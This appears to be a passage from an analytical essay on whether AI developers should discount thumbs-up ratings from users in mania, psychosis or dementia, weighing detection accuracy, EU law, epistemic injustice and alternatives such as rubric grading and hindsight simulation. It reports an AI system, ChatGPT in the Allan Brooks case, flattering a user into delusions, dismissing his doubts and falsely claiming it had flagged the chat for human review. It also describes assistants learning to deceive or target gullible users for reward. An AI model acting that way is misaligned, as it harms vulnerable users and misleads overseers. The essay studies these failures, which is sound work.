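Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies and found that 45% of psychiatric patients and 34% of medical patients lacked the capacity to consent to treatment or admission. Another review, of 37 studies, cited in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, found that a median of 29% of psychiatric patients lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports a figure of 64%, but only for admissions in which staff recorded an assessment, presumably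 because they doubted the patient's capacity.

The number of people judged to be impaired also depends on the threshold. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of 215 inpatients. About 2% lacked capacity when only the very lowest scores on the MacCAT-T interview counted, and 35% lacked it under the criteria in Irish law.

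Trained assessors who use the same method usually agree. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The kappas that Marcó-García and colleagues list are all 0.85 or higher. In many of those studies the assessors shared a single interview, which makes agreement easier. But when two interviewers saw 55 psychiatric patients separately, up to a week apart, kappa was still 0.82.

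Doctors who are busy with something else are much worse at noticing that a patient lacks capacity. Researchers who interviewed 159 people admitted to hospital with acute medical illnesses judged that about 50 lacked capacity. The patients' own medical teams had noticed only 12 of those 50. An AI developer is more like the medical teams than like the interviewers, because its users came for help with something else and nobody has spent twenty minutes asking them what they understood.

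### OpenAI's estimate

The main public figures are from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, that is about 630,000 people a week.

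OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve and its users change. It adds that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result for something so rare. The figure also counts people whose messages show signs of illness, not people who are ill, so it may miss a manic user who only wants help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI gives a separate figure of 0.15% of weekly users for explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and none for dementia or intoxication.

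OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether the users were unwell. Raw agreement also overstates reliability, since two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, then 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54, well below the figures for capacity interviews.

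OpenAI's 2026 updates don't revise the estimate for psychosis and mania, but *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time to recognise a risk that builds up over several conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Similar notes could help detect mania, because a week of messages sent at four in the morning is much better evidence than a single one. But a company would then have to keep notes on its users' mental states, and Anthropic would have to change its practice of not combining feedback with a user's other chats.

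### Reading illness from text

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) shows that a single conversation may contain little sign of a user's depression. The researchers collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. A quarter of the participants, 195 people, scored 10 or more, a common cut-off for moderate symptoms. Automatic labels, which the researchers describe as exploratory and not clinically validated, classed 6,639 conversations as about mental health. Even if all of these came from those 195 people, at least 86% of their 46,490 conversations were about something else. If users rate conversations of all kinds, most ratings from people with depression will therefore be for conversations about other topics, such as recipes or cover letters.

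Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Knowing*, 2026) had ten language models read adolescents' private Instagram messages and predict their answers to eight questionnaires. Where the errors were large, the team also examined the models' reasoning to see how the models had chosen and interpreted evidence. Comparing a prediction with the person's own answers is a better test than comparing it with another reader's impression. But even a perfect prediction of someone's questionnaire answers would not show whether that person can judge an AI assistant's reply.

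*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the case of the man with the hidden microphones. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. They then had a language model label the 391,562 messages using 28 categories. On a hand-labelled sample, agreement between the model and the humans (kappa) was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans themselves. A model can therefore label such messages about as consistently as a researcher can, though neither is as consistent as two clinicians assessing capacity.

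The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of these users' messages, so even among people with severe problems, a message picked at random would usually look unremarkable. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often the same labels would appear in healthy people's chats. They set out to describe these conversations and write that they were not trying to detect delusional conversations in general.

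Asking users about their diagnoses would still miss some people with impaired judgment. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Many of them would have had no diagnosis to report.

Because real cases are scarce, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. In their system, SIM-VAIL, a language model plays a user with a vulnerability, such as mania, and an intention, such as getting permission for something risky. It talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns while another model scores the chatbot's replies. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the replies were most worrying when the simulated user was psychotic or manic, and they grew worse as the conversations went on.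 Simulated healthy users with the same intentions received safer replies. Evidently, the vulnerable users' messages contained cues that the chatbots responded to.

This is still a long way from detecting impairment in real people. SIM-VAIL scores chatbots, and Weilnhammer and colleagues state that they did not design it to predict the risk to individuals. Its users are also instructed to display their symptoms. In the instructions published with *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, one manic user presents sleeplessness and impulsive risk-taking as proof of genius, but real people rarely show symptoms this openly. And when 27 clinicians rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were, their ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41, even though they could read the whole reply.

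### A good test for a rare condition

Suppose a developer builds a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it flags 90% of the users who have the condition and 1% of those who don't. No published detector of mania or psychosis in chatbot conversations has been shown to do this well.

OpenAI's estimate implies that 700 of every million users have the condition. The detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people, so only about 6% of its 10,623 flags are correct. Across 900 million weekly users, the detector would wrongly flag about 9 million people.

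The detector isn't bad, but the base rate is very low. The table shows how the same detector would perform elsewhere.

| Setting | Share with the condition | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients, with the incapacity rate from Lepping and colleagues | 45% | 99% |
| Late-night chats about quitting a job (invented figure) | 10% | 91% |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.07% | 6% |
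| ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 0.9% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) likewise takes three systems that screen for crisis messages and projects how the share of their flags that are correct changes with the prevalence of those messages.

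OpenAI's own detection may be far more specific than 99%. If 0.07% is the share of users it flagged, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of users. But most of those flags could still be mistakes, since that limit would hold even if all of them were.

Looking for mania only in conversations where it is fairly common would probably help less than the second row of the table suggests, because the detector is likely to be less specific there. Healthy people who are about to quit their jobs also write excited messages late at night, and they are much harder to distinguish from manic users than someone asking a cooking question is. If specificity fell to 80% in this category, only a third of the flags would be correct.

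Rarity also makes a detector hard to test. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, had clinicians look for cases in which a user mentioned suicide or self-injury and received no crisis resources. It reports an upper limit on the failure rate based on 600 random conversations. Under the rule of three, reviewers who find no failures in n conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For 600 conversations, that is 0.5%, about seven times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania. At a rate of 0.07%, a developer that wanted to test its detector on 100 real cases would have to review about 143,000 users to find them.

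### What a wrong flag costs

Wrongly flagging a user does less harm than a doctor wrongly finding a patient incapable, which can take away the patient's right to refuse an operation. The user loses only some of one rating's influence on a model that millions of people use. A detector whose flags are wrong 94% of the time might therefore be acceptable for discounting feedback, though it would be intolerable if each flag sent a message to the user's family. It would flag about 1% of users, and if its mistakes were random, dropping 1% of the ratings would hardly change the assistant.

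Mistakes in detecting impairment would probably affect some groups more than others. A Pentecostal woman may write that God told her to leave her job. A widower may mention that he still hears his wife's voice in the kitchen, as many bereaved people do. An autistic user might send pages of minute detail about one subject in the middle of the night, and someone writing in a third language can seem disorganised when they only lack vocabulary. OpenAI has not published error rates for groups like these.

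A detector can be accurate overall and still make many such errors within one group. Suppose that 2% of a million users belong to a religious community whose members often describe messages from God, and that the detector wrongly flags 30% of them. That is 6,000 people, or 60% of all the false flags. The detector still has 99% specificity overall, because it wrongly flags only about 0.4% of everyone else. These users may also supply most of the ratings on replies about prayer, so discounting their feedback would remove much of what the assistant could learn about how to talk to them.

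Even researchers have trouble separating biased assessments from real differences. Two of the studies that Marcó-García and colleagues reviewed found lower rates of capacity among Black psychiatric inpatients than among white ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm. A developer that has only a conversation can't make that adjustment.

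Wrongly flagging unimpaired users can also defeat the purpose of discounting. In the invented example of 100 comparisons between a validating reply and a cautious one, 80 came from impaired users, who mostly preferred validation. A detector that caught only half of the impaired users' choices would leave validation with 70% of the remaining choices, even if it made no false flags. If it caught 90% of them, validation would fall to 47% and the cautious reply would win. But if it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the unimpaired users' choices, the two replies would tie at 12 each. When few unimpaired users rate the replies, losing some of their ratings matters because they tend to favour caution.

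### Symptoms, stories and incapacity

Even a detector that always identified mania correctly would not show whether a user's rating is unreliable. Someone assessing a patient's capacity can ask questions, but a chat contains only what the user happened to type. For example, a user with mania who gives a thumbs-down to advice about sleep may not have written why, and his rating of website code would have to be judged separately.

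Most of the psychiatric patients in Lepping and colleagues' review could make the decision in question, even though many were ill enough to be in hospital. As a rough illustration, suppose that 6% of flags are correct and that 45% of correctly flagged users were unable to judge the reply they rated. Fewer than 3 flags in 100 would then identify a user who was unable to judge the reply. The true figure could be higher for replies that praise a manic user's plans and would be much lower for recipes.

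Fiction can also look like impairment. A novelist might spend an evening writing in the first person as a paranoid narrator and give a thumbs-up to the reply that best continues the delusion. The rating is sound, because the novelist needed that reply. Such writing can be convincing. No ill person wrote any of the simulated exchanges in SIM-VAIL, yet the clinicians called 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine in tone and only 1% clearly artificial.

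Discarding everything that looks like role-play would also be a mistake. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot and kept refining a ritual message meant to preserve its personality. The chatbot told the user that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A story can turn into a belief over weeks, and a single conversation from the middle of that period might not show whether the user still saw it as a story. Unlike a clinician, a developer reading the conversation months later can't ask the user.

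### Limits in European law

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that seemingly harmless conversations can reveal people's mental states. In the European Union, a company that infers mental states from conversations is handling health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts mental health data in a special category, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

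This rule probably covers uncertain and mistaken inferences too. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. If 94% of a detector's flags were wrong, its operator would therefore still need a legal basis for all of them.

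The GDPR doesn't cover data that is truly anonymous. Removing a user's ID may not be enough, since a long conversation about someone's marriage, employer and home town can still identify them. A developer could ask for explicit consent instead, but a user in a manic episode might not be able to give it. It would be better to ask when the person opens the account, although some people will be unwell then too.

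Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover the analysis of written text. Software that judged a user's mood from the speed of their speech would come closer to what the Act regulates. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act doesn't ban such software, but it requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026.

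Another ban that took effect on the same day in 2025 could give developers a reason to pay attention to impaired users' ratings. It covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Distortion can count even if nobody intended it. Being drunk probably isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, but bipolar disorder may well be covered. If an assistant had learned from manic users' thumbs-up to encourage other manic users to spend their savings, its developer might have to explain to a regulator why it had trained on those ratings at full weight.

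## Would discounting demean the users concerned?

A regulator might want a manic user's thumbs-up to count for less, but the user might find that insulting. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder learns that a company has quietly given her ratings less weight. She could object that the company disbelieved her because of her illness, or that it ranked her judgment below other people's. She could also object that she has lost her say in how the assistant behaves, or that the assistant will now serve people like her badly. A developer might commit any one of these wrongs without the others. It could also wrong her in the opposite way, by treating praise she gave during a delusion as her considered opinion.

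### When is disbelief prejudice?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener trusts someone less than they deserve because of a prejudice about who they are. Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) takes its main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape, although his lawyer has shown that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. As Fricker reads the novel, the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson because of their prejudice.

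Fricker thinks listeners should match their trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Trusting someone too little isn't always an injustice. In another of her examples, a philosopher gives little weight to a stranger's opinion on ethics because a website listed him under medicine, though he is a medical ethicist. Fricker calls this an innocent error. Even if the philosopher had searched carelessly, the stranger would have suffered no testimonial injustice, because that requires prejudice.

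By this standard, a developer could fairly give less weight to manic users' approval of risky plans if it had measured how often they later change their minds. Discounting all ratings from a person with bipolar disorder, even their ratings of recipes, would be unfair. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Holly Dubois calls it a fallacy to assume that anyone with this diagnosis has persistently reduced decision-making ability.

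Psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about how often doctors cross this line. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) describe a young man on a ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, but it was true. They also warn that listeners may conclude from one delusion that nothing a person with schizophrenia believes is credible, and they note that people with mild to moderate dementia can be much more reliable than others assume. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* recounts the experience of Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional who went through a period of distress. His colleagues took his reports of reactions to a prescribed drug less seriously than they had taken his word before.

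Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, reply that mental illness, unlike race and gender, often affects how reliable someone is. They accept that psychiatrists sometimes treat patients unjustly, but say that a few cases don't show such injustice is common. If a new patient claimed to be Elon Musk's adult son, they would doubt him at first, then call his relatives, read his records and interview him again. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, answer that reports of unfair disbelief have persisted despite such checks. They want psychiatrists to stop treating everything a patient says as a symptom, but don't ask them to believe all of it.

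Kious and colleagues think doubt is acceptable partly because a doctor goes on to check. Their defence would not cover most ways of discounting ratings, because a developer that lowers a rating's weight without checking it never learns whether the doubt was justified.

Without published evidence that manic users are worse raters, a developer that discounted their ratings today would mostly be relying on a common belief about mental illness. That belief may be right, but the developer probably accepts everyone else's ratings unchecked, although those can be unreliable too. Demanding reliability only from people who are ill looks like prejudice, whatever the developer intended.

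### What a secret ranking expresses

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that treating people differently because of a trait is wrong when it demeans them. Refusing driving licences to people under 16 presumably demeans nobody, whereas refusing to hire women between 20 and 40 plausibly does. On Hellman's account, to demean someone is to express that they are less worthy of concern and respect while having power over them. A person can do this without being prejudiced.

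A developer clearly has power over how its users' ratings count, but what it expresses by discounting them depends on the rule it adopts. If it gives less weight to any thumbs-up on a response that praises an irreversible plan, it is judging a kind of rating, whereas if it gives less weight to manic users' ratings, it is judging a kind of person, even if both rules discount exactly the same ratings.

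Whether discounting demeans users also depends on how they have been treated before. Someone who was drunk on Saturday is credible again on Sunday, and probably wouldn't mind that a company had ignored the ratings they gave while drunk. But people with a psychiatric diagnosis may be doubted by employers, police and doctors for years. Fricker calls testimonial injustice "systematic" when the prejudice behind it follows someone through different parts of life in this way, and she regards systematic injustice as the central case.

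On Hellman's view, a secret rule could demean users who never hear about it, because the wrong lies in what the act means and not in hurt feelings. A contemptuous remark behind someone's back can demean them in the same way. The engineers and contractors who handled the data would also see the label, and they might leak it.

Some philosophers reject this emphasis on meaning and think wrongful discrimination depends on the discriminator's attitude or on the resulting harm. On the harm view, a secret discount wrongs users only if it makes something worse for them, such as the assistant. A developer that sincerely wanted to protect people might not be discriminating wrongfully on the attitude view, even if its rule named an illness. The developer can avoid most of this dispute by writing a rule about ratings that doesn't mention illness.

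### Are ratings like votes?

Maine used to bar people under guardianship for mental illness from voting. Three women challenged the ban in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001), and a federal court struck it down because a person under guardianship may still understand what voting is and what effect it has. Paul Appelbaum and two colleagues later built a short interview around this standard. The interviewer asks people what happens on election day, how voters' choices produce a winner, and which of two imaginary candidates they prefer. People with mild Alzheimer's disease generally did well.

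The UN disability committee rejects even a test as easy as this. In 2013, it held in a case brought by six Hungarians under guardianship that taking away someone's vote after an individual assessment is still discrimination. Under either approach, the man with the business plan could vote during a manic episode, since he knows what an election is. If ratings were votes, the developer would have no right to discount his.

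In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to people with more education or more demanding jobs, while ordinary voters kept one each. He thought only a fool would mind that some people's opinions carry more weight, but "every one has a right to feel insulted by being made a nobody". By analogy, a developer could give a rating less weight without dropping it. However, the lower weight may change nothing when only impaired users write a certain kind of prompt.

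But ratings differ from votes in ways that weaken the comparison. Each citizen gets one vote, whereas a user who rates 500 replies has roughly a hundred times the influence of one who rates 5, and few people would say the less active user has lost a right. Users can also switch to another assistant, while citizens must obey whoever wins. Finally, a vote counts whether or not the voter is right, but developers currently treat ratings as evidence, which they may give more or less weight.

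The comparison is stronger for groups than for individuals. One manic user loses almost nothing when developers discard their thumbs-up. But discarding the ratings of all manic users would leave people with a serious illness no influence over a system that many of them rely on, without giving them a hearing first.

### Worse replies for the people left out

People often notice problems that others miss in replies about their own condition. In 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and annotated its answers. They rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they noticed subtler stereotypes, such as stories in which disabled people mainly serve to inspire others. Many raters without a disability would probably have liked those stories.

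Counting everyone equally doesn't guarantee that a small group gets what it needs. In *How are hermeneutical injustices encoded in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)?*, Mockaitytė considers people with ADHD, who make up 2% to 4% of adults. She argues that even if they made up the same share of raters, other people's preferences might overwhelm theirs. Her paper is a student's literature review, not an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports her argument. If 3% of raters want short replies in numbered steps and 97% want flowing paragraphs, a reward model that can't tell the two groups apart will favour paragraphs, even when every rating has full weight.

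A model that can tell groups of users apart might learn to give each group what it prefers. Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant came to target gullible users in this way. An assistant could also learn that people with paranoid beliefs respond better to a question about what happened than to a flat denial. A group's ratings are therefore both most valuable and most dangerous when the model can identify the group, and a developer that drops them all to prevent the harm also loses the benefit.

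Experts disagree about whether people with severe mental illness should use AI for their mental health. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' publication, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman favours restricting its use among people with psychotic disorders and those at risk of suicide. Dubois replies, in effect, that many of them have nothing else. More than half of US counties have no access to a psychiatrist, and people with severe panic disorder may be afraid to leave home. According to the Academy, few studies separate participants by diagnosis, so it is hard to say which groups these tools help or harm. Discarding these users' feedback would make that harder.

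A developer could at least check whose views the model underrepresents. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) proposes a way to measure how fairly a model trained on people's preferences represents their different views. But to use this measure for people with bipolar disorder, a developer would need to know which raters have the disorder. That probably means working with volunteers who agree to disclose their diagnosis.

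### Praise that the person later rejects

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Within days, it persuaded him that he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics, and soon afterwards that this mathematics could break the encryption protecting the world's banks and governments. The *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he mentioned that his brother thought he was manic, it told him that he wasn't. On ChatGPT's advice, he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks began peeking through his curtains, expecting a black van to take him away.

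The episode ended after about three weeks, when Brooks described his discovery to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

Brooks may never have rated any of ChatGPT's replies, but suppose he had given a thumbs-up to the one about his brother. If OpenAI had trained on that rating, ChatGPT might have become slightly more likely to tell other users that a worried relative doesn't understand. By the end of the month, Brooks was telling ChatGPT that it was dangerous, and he has since left his job to work for a support group for people with similar experiences. It would be strange to say that counting his thumbs-up in full respects his judgment, since his approval would then contribute to the kind of harm he now works to prevent.

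Fricker considers whether trusting someone too much can also wrong them. She thinks a single instance usually doesn't. But she imagines a member of a ruling elite whose admirers flatter him until he can't hear criticism, and concludes that he has "quite literally been made a fool of". ChatGPT flattered Brooks over about 300 hours. The flattery came from ChatGPT's replies, not from how OpenAI weighted ratings, so Fricker's argument doesn't show that counting his thumbs-up would be an injustice to him. It does suggest that giving his ratings full weight isn't automatically the respectful choice, particularly if it leads the assistant to flatter someone else in the same way.

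Other people describe similar reversals. Joe Alary, another member of the support group, refused mood stabilisers after his chatbot validated his doubts about them. When he realised that his project was worthless, he deleted the chatbot's files, sat on the floor and wept. A man named Jacquez told Futurism's *Reality Break* that in earlier episodes he had recognised his delusions and sought treatment, but that ChatGPT "kept me down the rabbit hole". According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), Michael Lines could not face reading his logs for six months.

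These accounts come from people who joined a support group, sued or spoke to journalists, so they can't show how often people later reject what they had approved of. Someone who still believes in their discovery has no reason to do any of those things, and in Anthropic's study most users with false beliefs seemed to still hold them. A person with advancing dementia won't recover and look back, so a later change of mind can't justify discounting their ratings.

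Brooks's case also shows that a developer who ignored everything a deluded person writes would lose accurate criticism. In the middle of the episode, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it realised "the level of hype man you have become". He had spotted the problem, though he couldn't yet act on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they flagged ChatGPT for unwavering agreement in 86% of its messages and for telling Brooks he was unique in 91%.

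Brooks's complaint afterwards was among the most useful feedback he could have given. He could explain how ChatGPT had talked him out of his doubts, and he offered the full transcripts so that OpenAI could protect other users. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that he first asked ChatGPT to report itself. It said it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, he got another generic reply encouraging him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. An employee eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

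Software that looks for signs of psychosis might have done no better than the support team. Brooks's complaint described a tractor beam, a personal energy shield, warnings to the National Security Agency and a belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. He was reporting a delusion he no longer had, but the software could easily have flagged his message and discounted it.

### Discounting without demeaning

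A developer could avoid most of these wrongs, but only by discounting individual ratings rather than users, which would rule out the simplest methods. Brooks's hypothetical thumbs-up for the reply about his brother could count for less while his "hype man" remark counted in full. The company would not flag his account, and what he typed in May would not affect how it treated his ratings in June.

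To avoid demeaning users, a discounting rule would also have to apply the same test to everyone. If approval of flattery is poor evidence that a reply was good, this holds whether the approval comes from a well-rested executive or someone in a manic episode. A neutrally worded rule can still mainly affect one group, as might happen if it treated every mention of a message from God as a warning sign. The developer should therefore check whose ratings the rule removes, and change the rule if it affects some groups more than others without good reason.

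Users should know about the policy in advance. Telling someone in the middle of a psychotic episode that the company has discounted their opinion would be cruel and might confirm their fears. A plain explanation beside the rating buttons would be better, with examples of which ratings count for less and why. Some people with dementia won't understand it, but their families and advocates can, and so can journalists. Publishing the rule would also be a check on the developer, because a rule that a company is embarrassed to explain to the people it affects is probably demeaning.

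Finally, a low weight in training must not stop anyone from reading a complaint. The developer can decide that a thumbs-down shouldn't change the model and still have a person read what the user wrote, especially when the user reports harm. OpenAI's support team pointed Brooks to the thumbs-down button. If the company had also been discounting his ratings because of what he had typed during the delusion, nobody would have acted on a warning he sent that way.

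## Can the signal be corrected without judging the person?

Developers can correct or replace misleading ratings in several ways that don't, at least in principle, require judging anyone's mental state. For example, when ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he wasn't manic, the reply was bad however he might have rated it. OpenAI could train the model to avoid such replies without deciding whether Brooks was a reliable rater.

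### Judging the reply

A developer can write down what a good reply looks like and give that standard priority over users' ratings. Clinicians can help write the standard and grade replies against it. They can't grade every reply an assistant produces in training, so developers also use AI feedback, in which another model does the grading. Suppose the standard forbids calling an irreversible plan brilliant without mentioning the risks. A reply that does so gets a low score whether it went to the sleepless man, who gave it a thumbs-up, or to a well-rested executive.

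In 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies and advised the company on its approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, which it used to teach the model and track its progress. The table shows OpenAI's reported results for an updated version of GPT-5.

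| Area | Replies that met the standard, by automated grading | Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' grading | Estimated fall in substandard replies in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% before, 92% after | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% before, 91% after | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% before, 97% after | 42% | About 80% |

The first two columns of results come from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the automated grader did. For psychosis and mania, the grader found that failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found a 39% drop. The baselines differ, because the grader compared the update with the previous GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. But the grader also checked for the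 behaviour that OpenAI had taught the model, and the clinicians may have noticed other faults. None of these figures shows whether users were better off afterwards.

Clinicians may also disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies on eight factors, using the same instructions. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a statistic for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about ADHD.

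Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. A developer who averages their scores may train the assistant towards a compromise that none of them would defend.

Narrower questions produce much better agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two raters answered the questions for 64 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The best AI judge agreed with the raters' consensus almost as well, at 0.75, though another reached only 0.56. *AI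 Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) likewise found good agreement on suicide risk, both among clinicians and between their consensus and an AI judge. However, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that AI judges' scores broadly followed human ratings but were systematically inflated.

Agreement about whether a reply meets a standard doesn't show that the standard is right. Reese and colleagues count challenging a delusion as a fault, because it is unlikely to help and may send the person looking for more evidence. OpenAI published a model reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" and then suggests breathing and grounding exercises. It would apparently fail Reese and colleagues' criteria twice, for challenging the delusion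 and for giving advice other than to seek professional help.

Someone has to choose between these standards, and currently the developer does. This moves some of the paternalism from how the developer treats a user's rating to how the assistant replies. The man with the business plan may never learn why the assistant won't call his plan brilliant, or who made that decision.

But an adviser who declines to praise a plan doesn't stop anyone from carrying it out. The man can still resign, and the assistant can still draft his letter. The standard becomes paternalistic if it requires the assistant to refuse the letter for his own good, or to steer him towards the life its developer thinks best. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions. A standard is easier to defend when it covers honesty about facts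 and risks, applies to every user, and is public so that people can object to it.

Judging the reply doesn't always avoid judging the person either. An assistant can follow a rule against calling irreversible plans brilliant without knowing anything about the user's health, but to follow a rule against validating delusions it has to recognise one, and a woman who writes that her ex-husband has put a tracker in her car may be right. Information about the user can make replies better. OpenAI found that its notes on earlier signs of danger improved safe replies by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they may contain mistakes about people. Still, using an inference about someone to answer them carefully doesn't reduce the weight given to their opinion.

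### Asking after the consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out. Mania distorts those expectations, and an assistant can distort anyone's by exaggerating. A developer could ask for ratings after people know the outcome, which is the idea behind OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version that doesn't require waiting. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the new method, called hindsight simulation, the shopper gave the rating after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as discovering that a television lacked the resolution they needed.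 A larger Llama model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes during training.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claims. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, a user who rates the answer immediately may reward the claim. The simulation uses the television's real features, so the false claim earns no reward. According to Liang and colleagues, even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

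They then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. Each person rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
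|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown that one of them was misleading its users. The participants were ordinary people, so the method can correct errors unrelated to illness. Its effect on flattery is less clear. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.667 after hindsight training, and 0.700 after ordinary RLHF.

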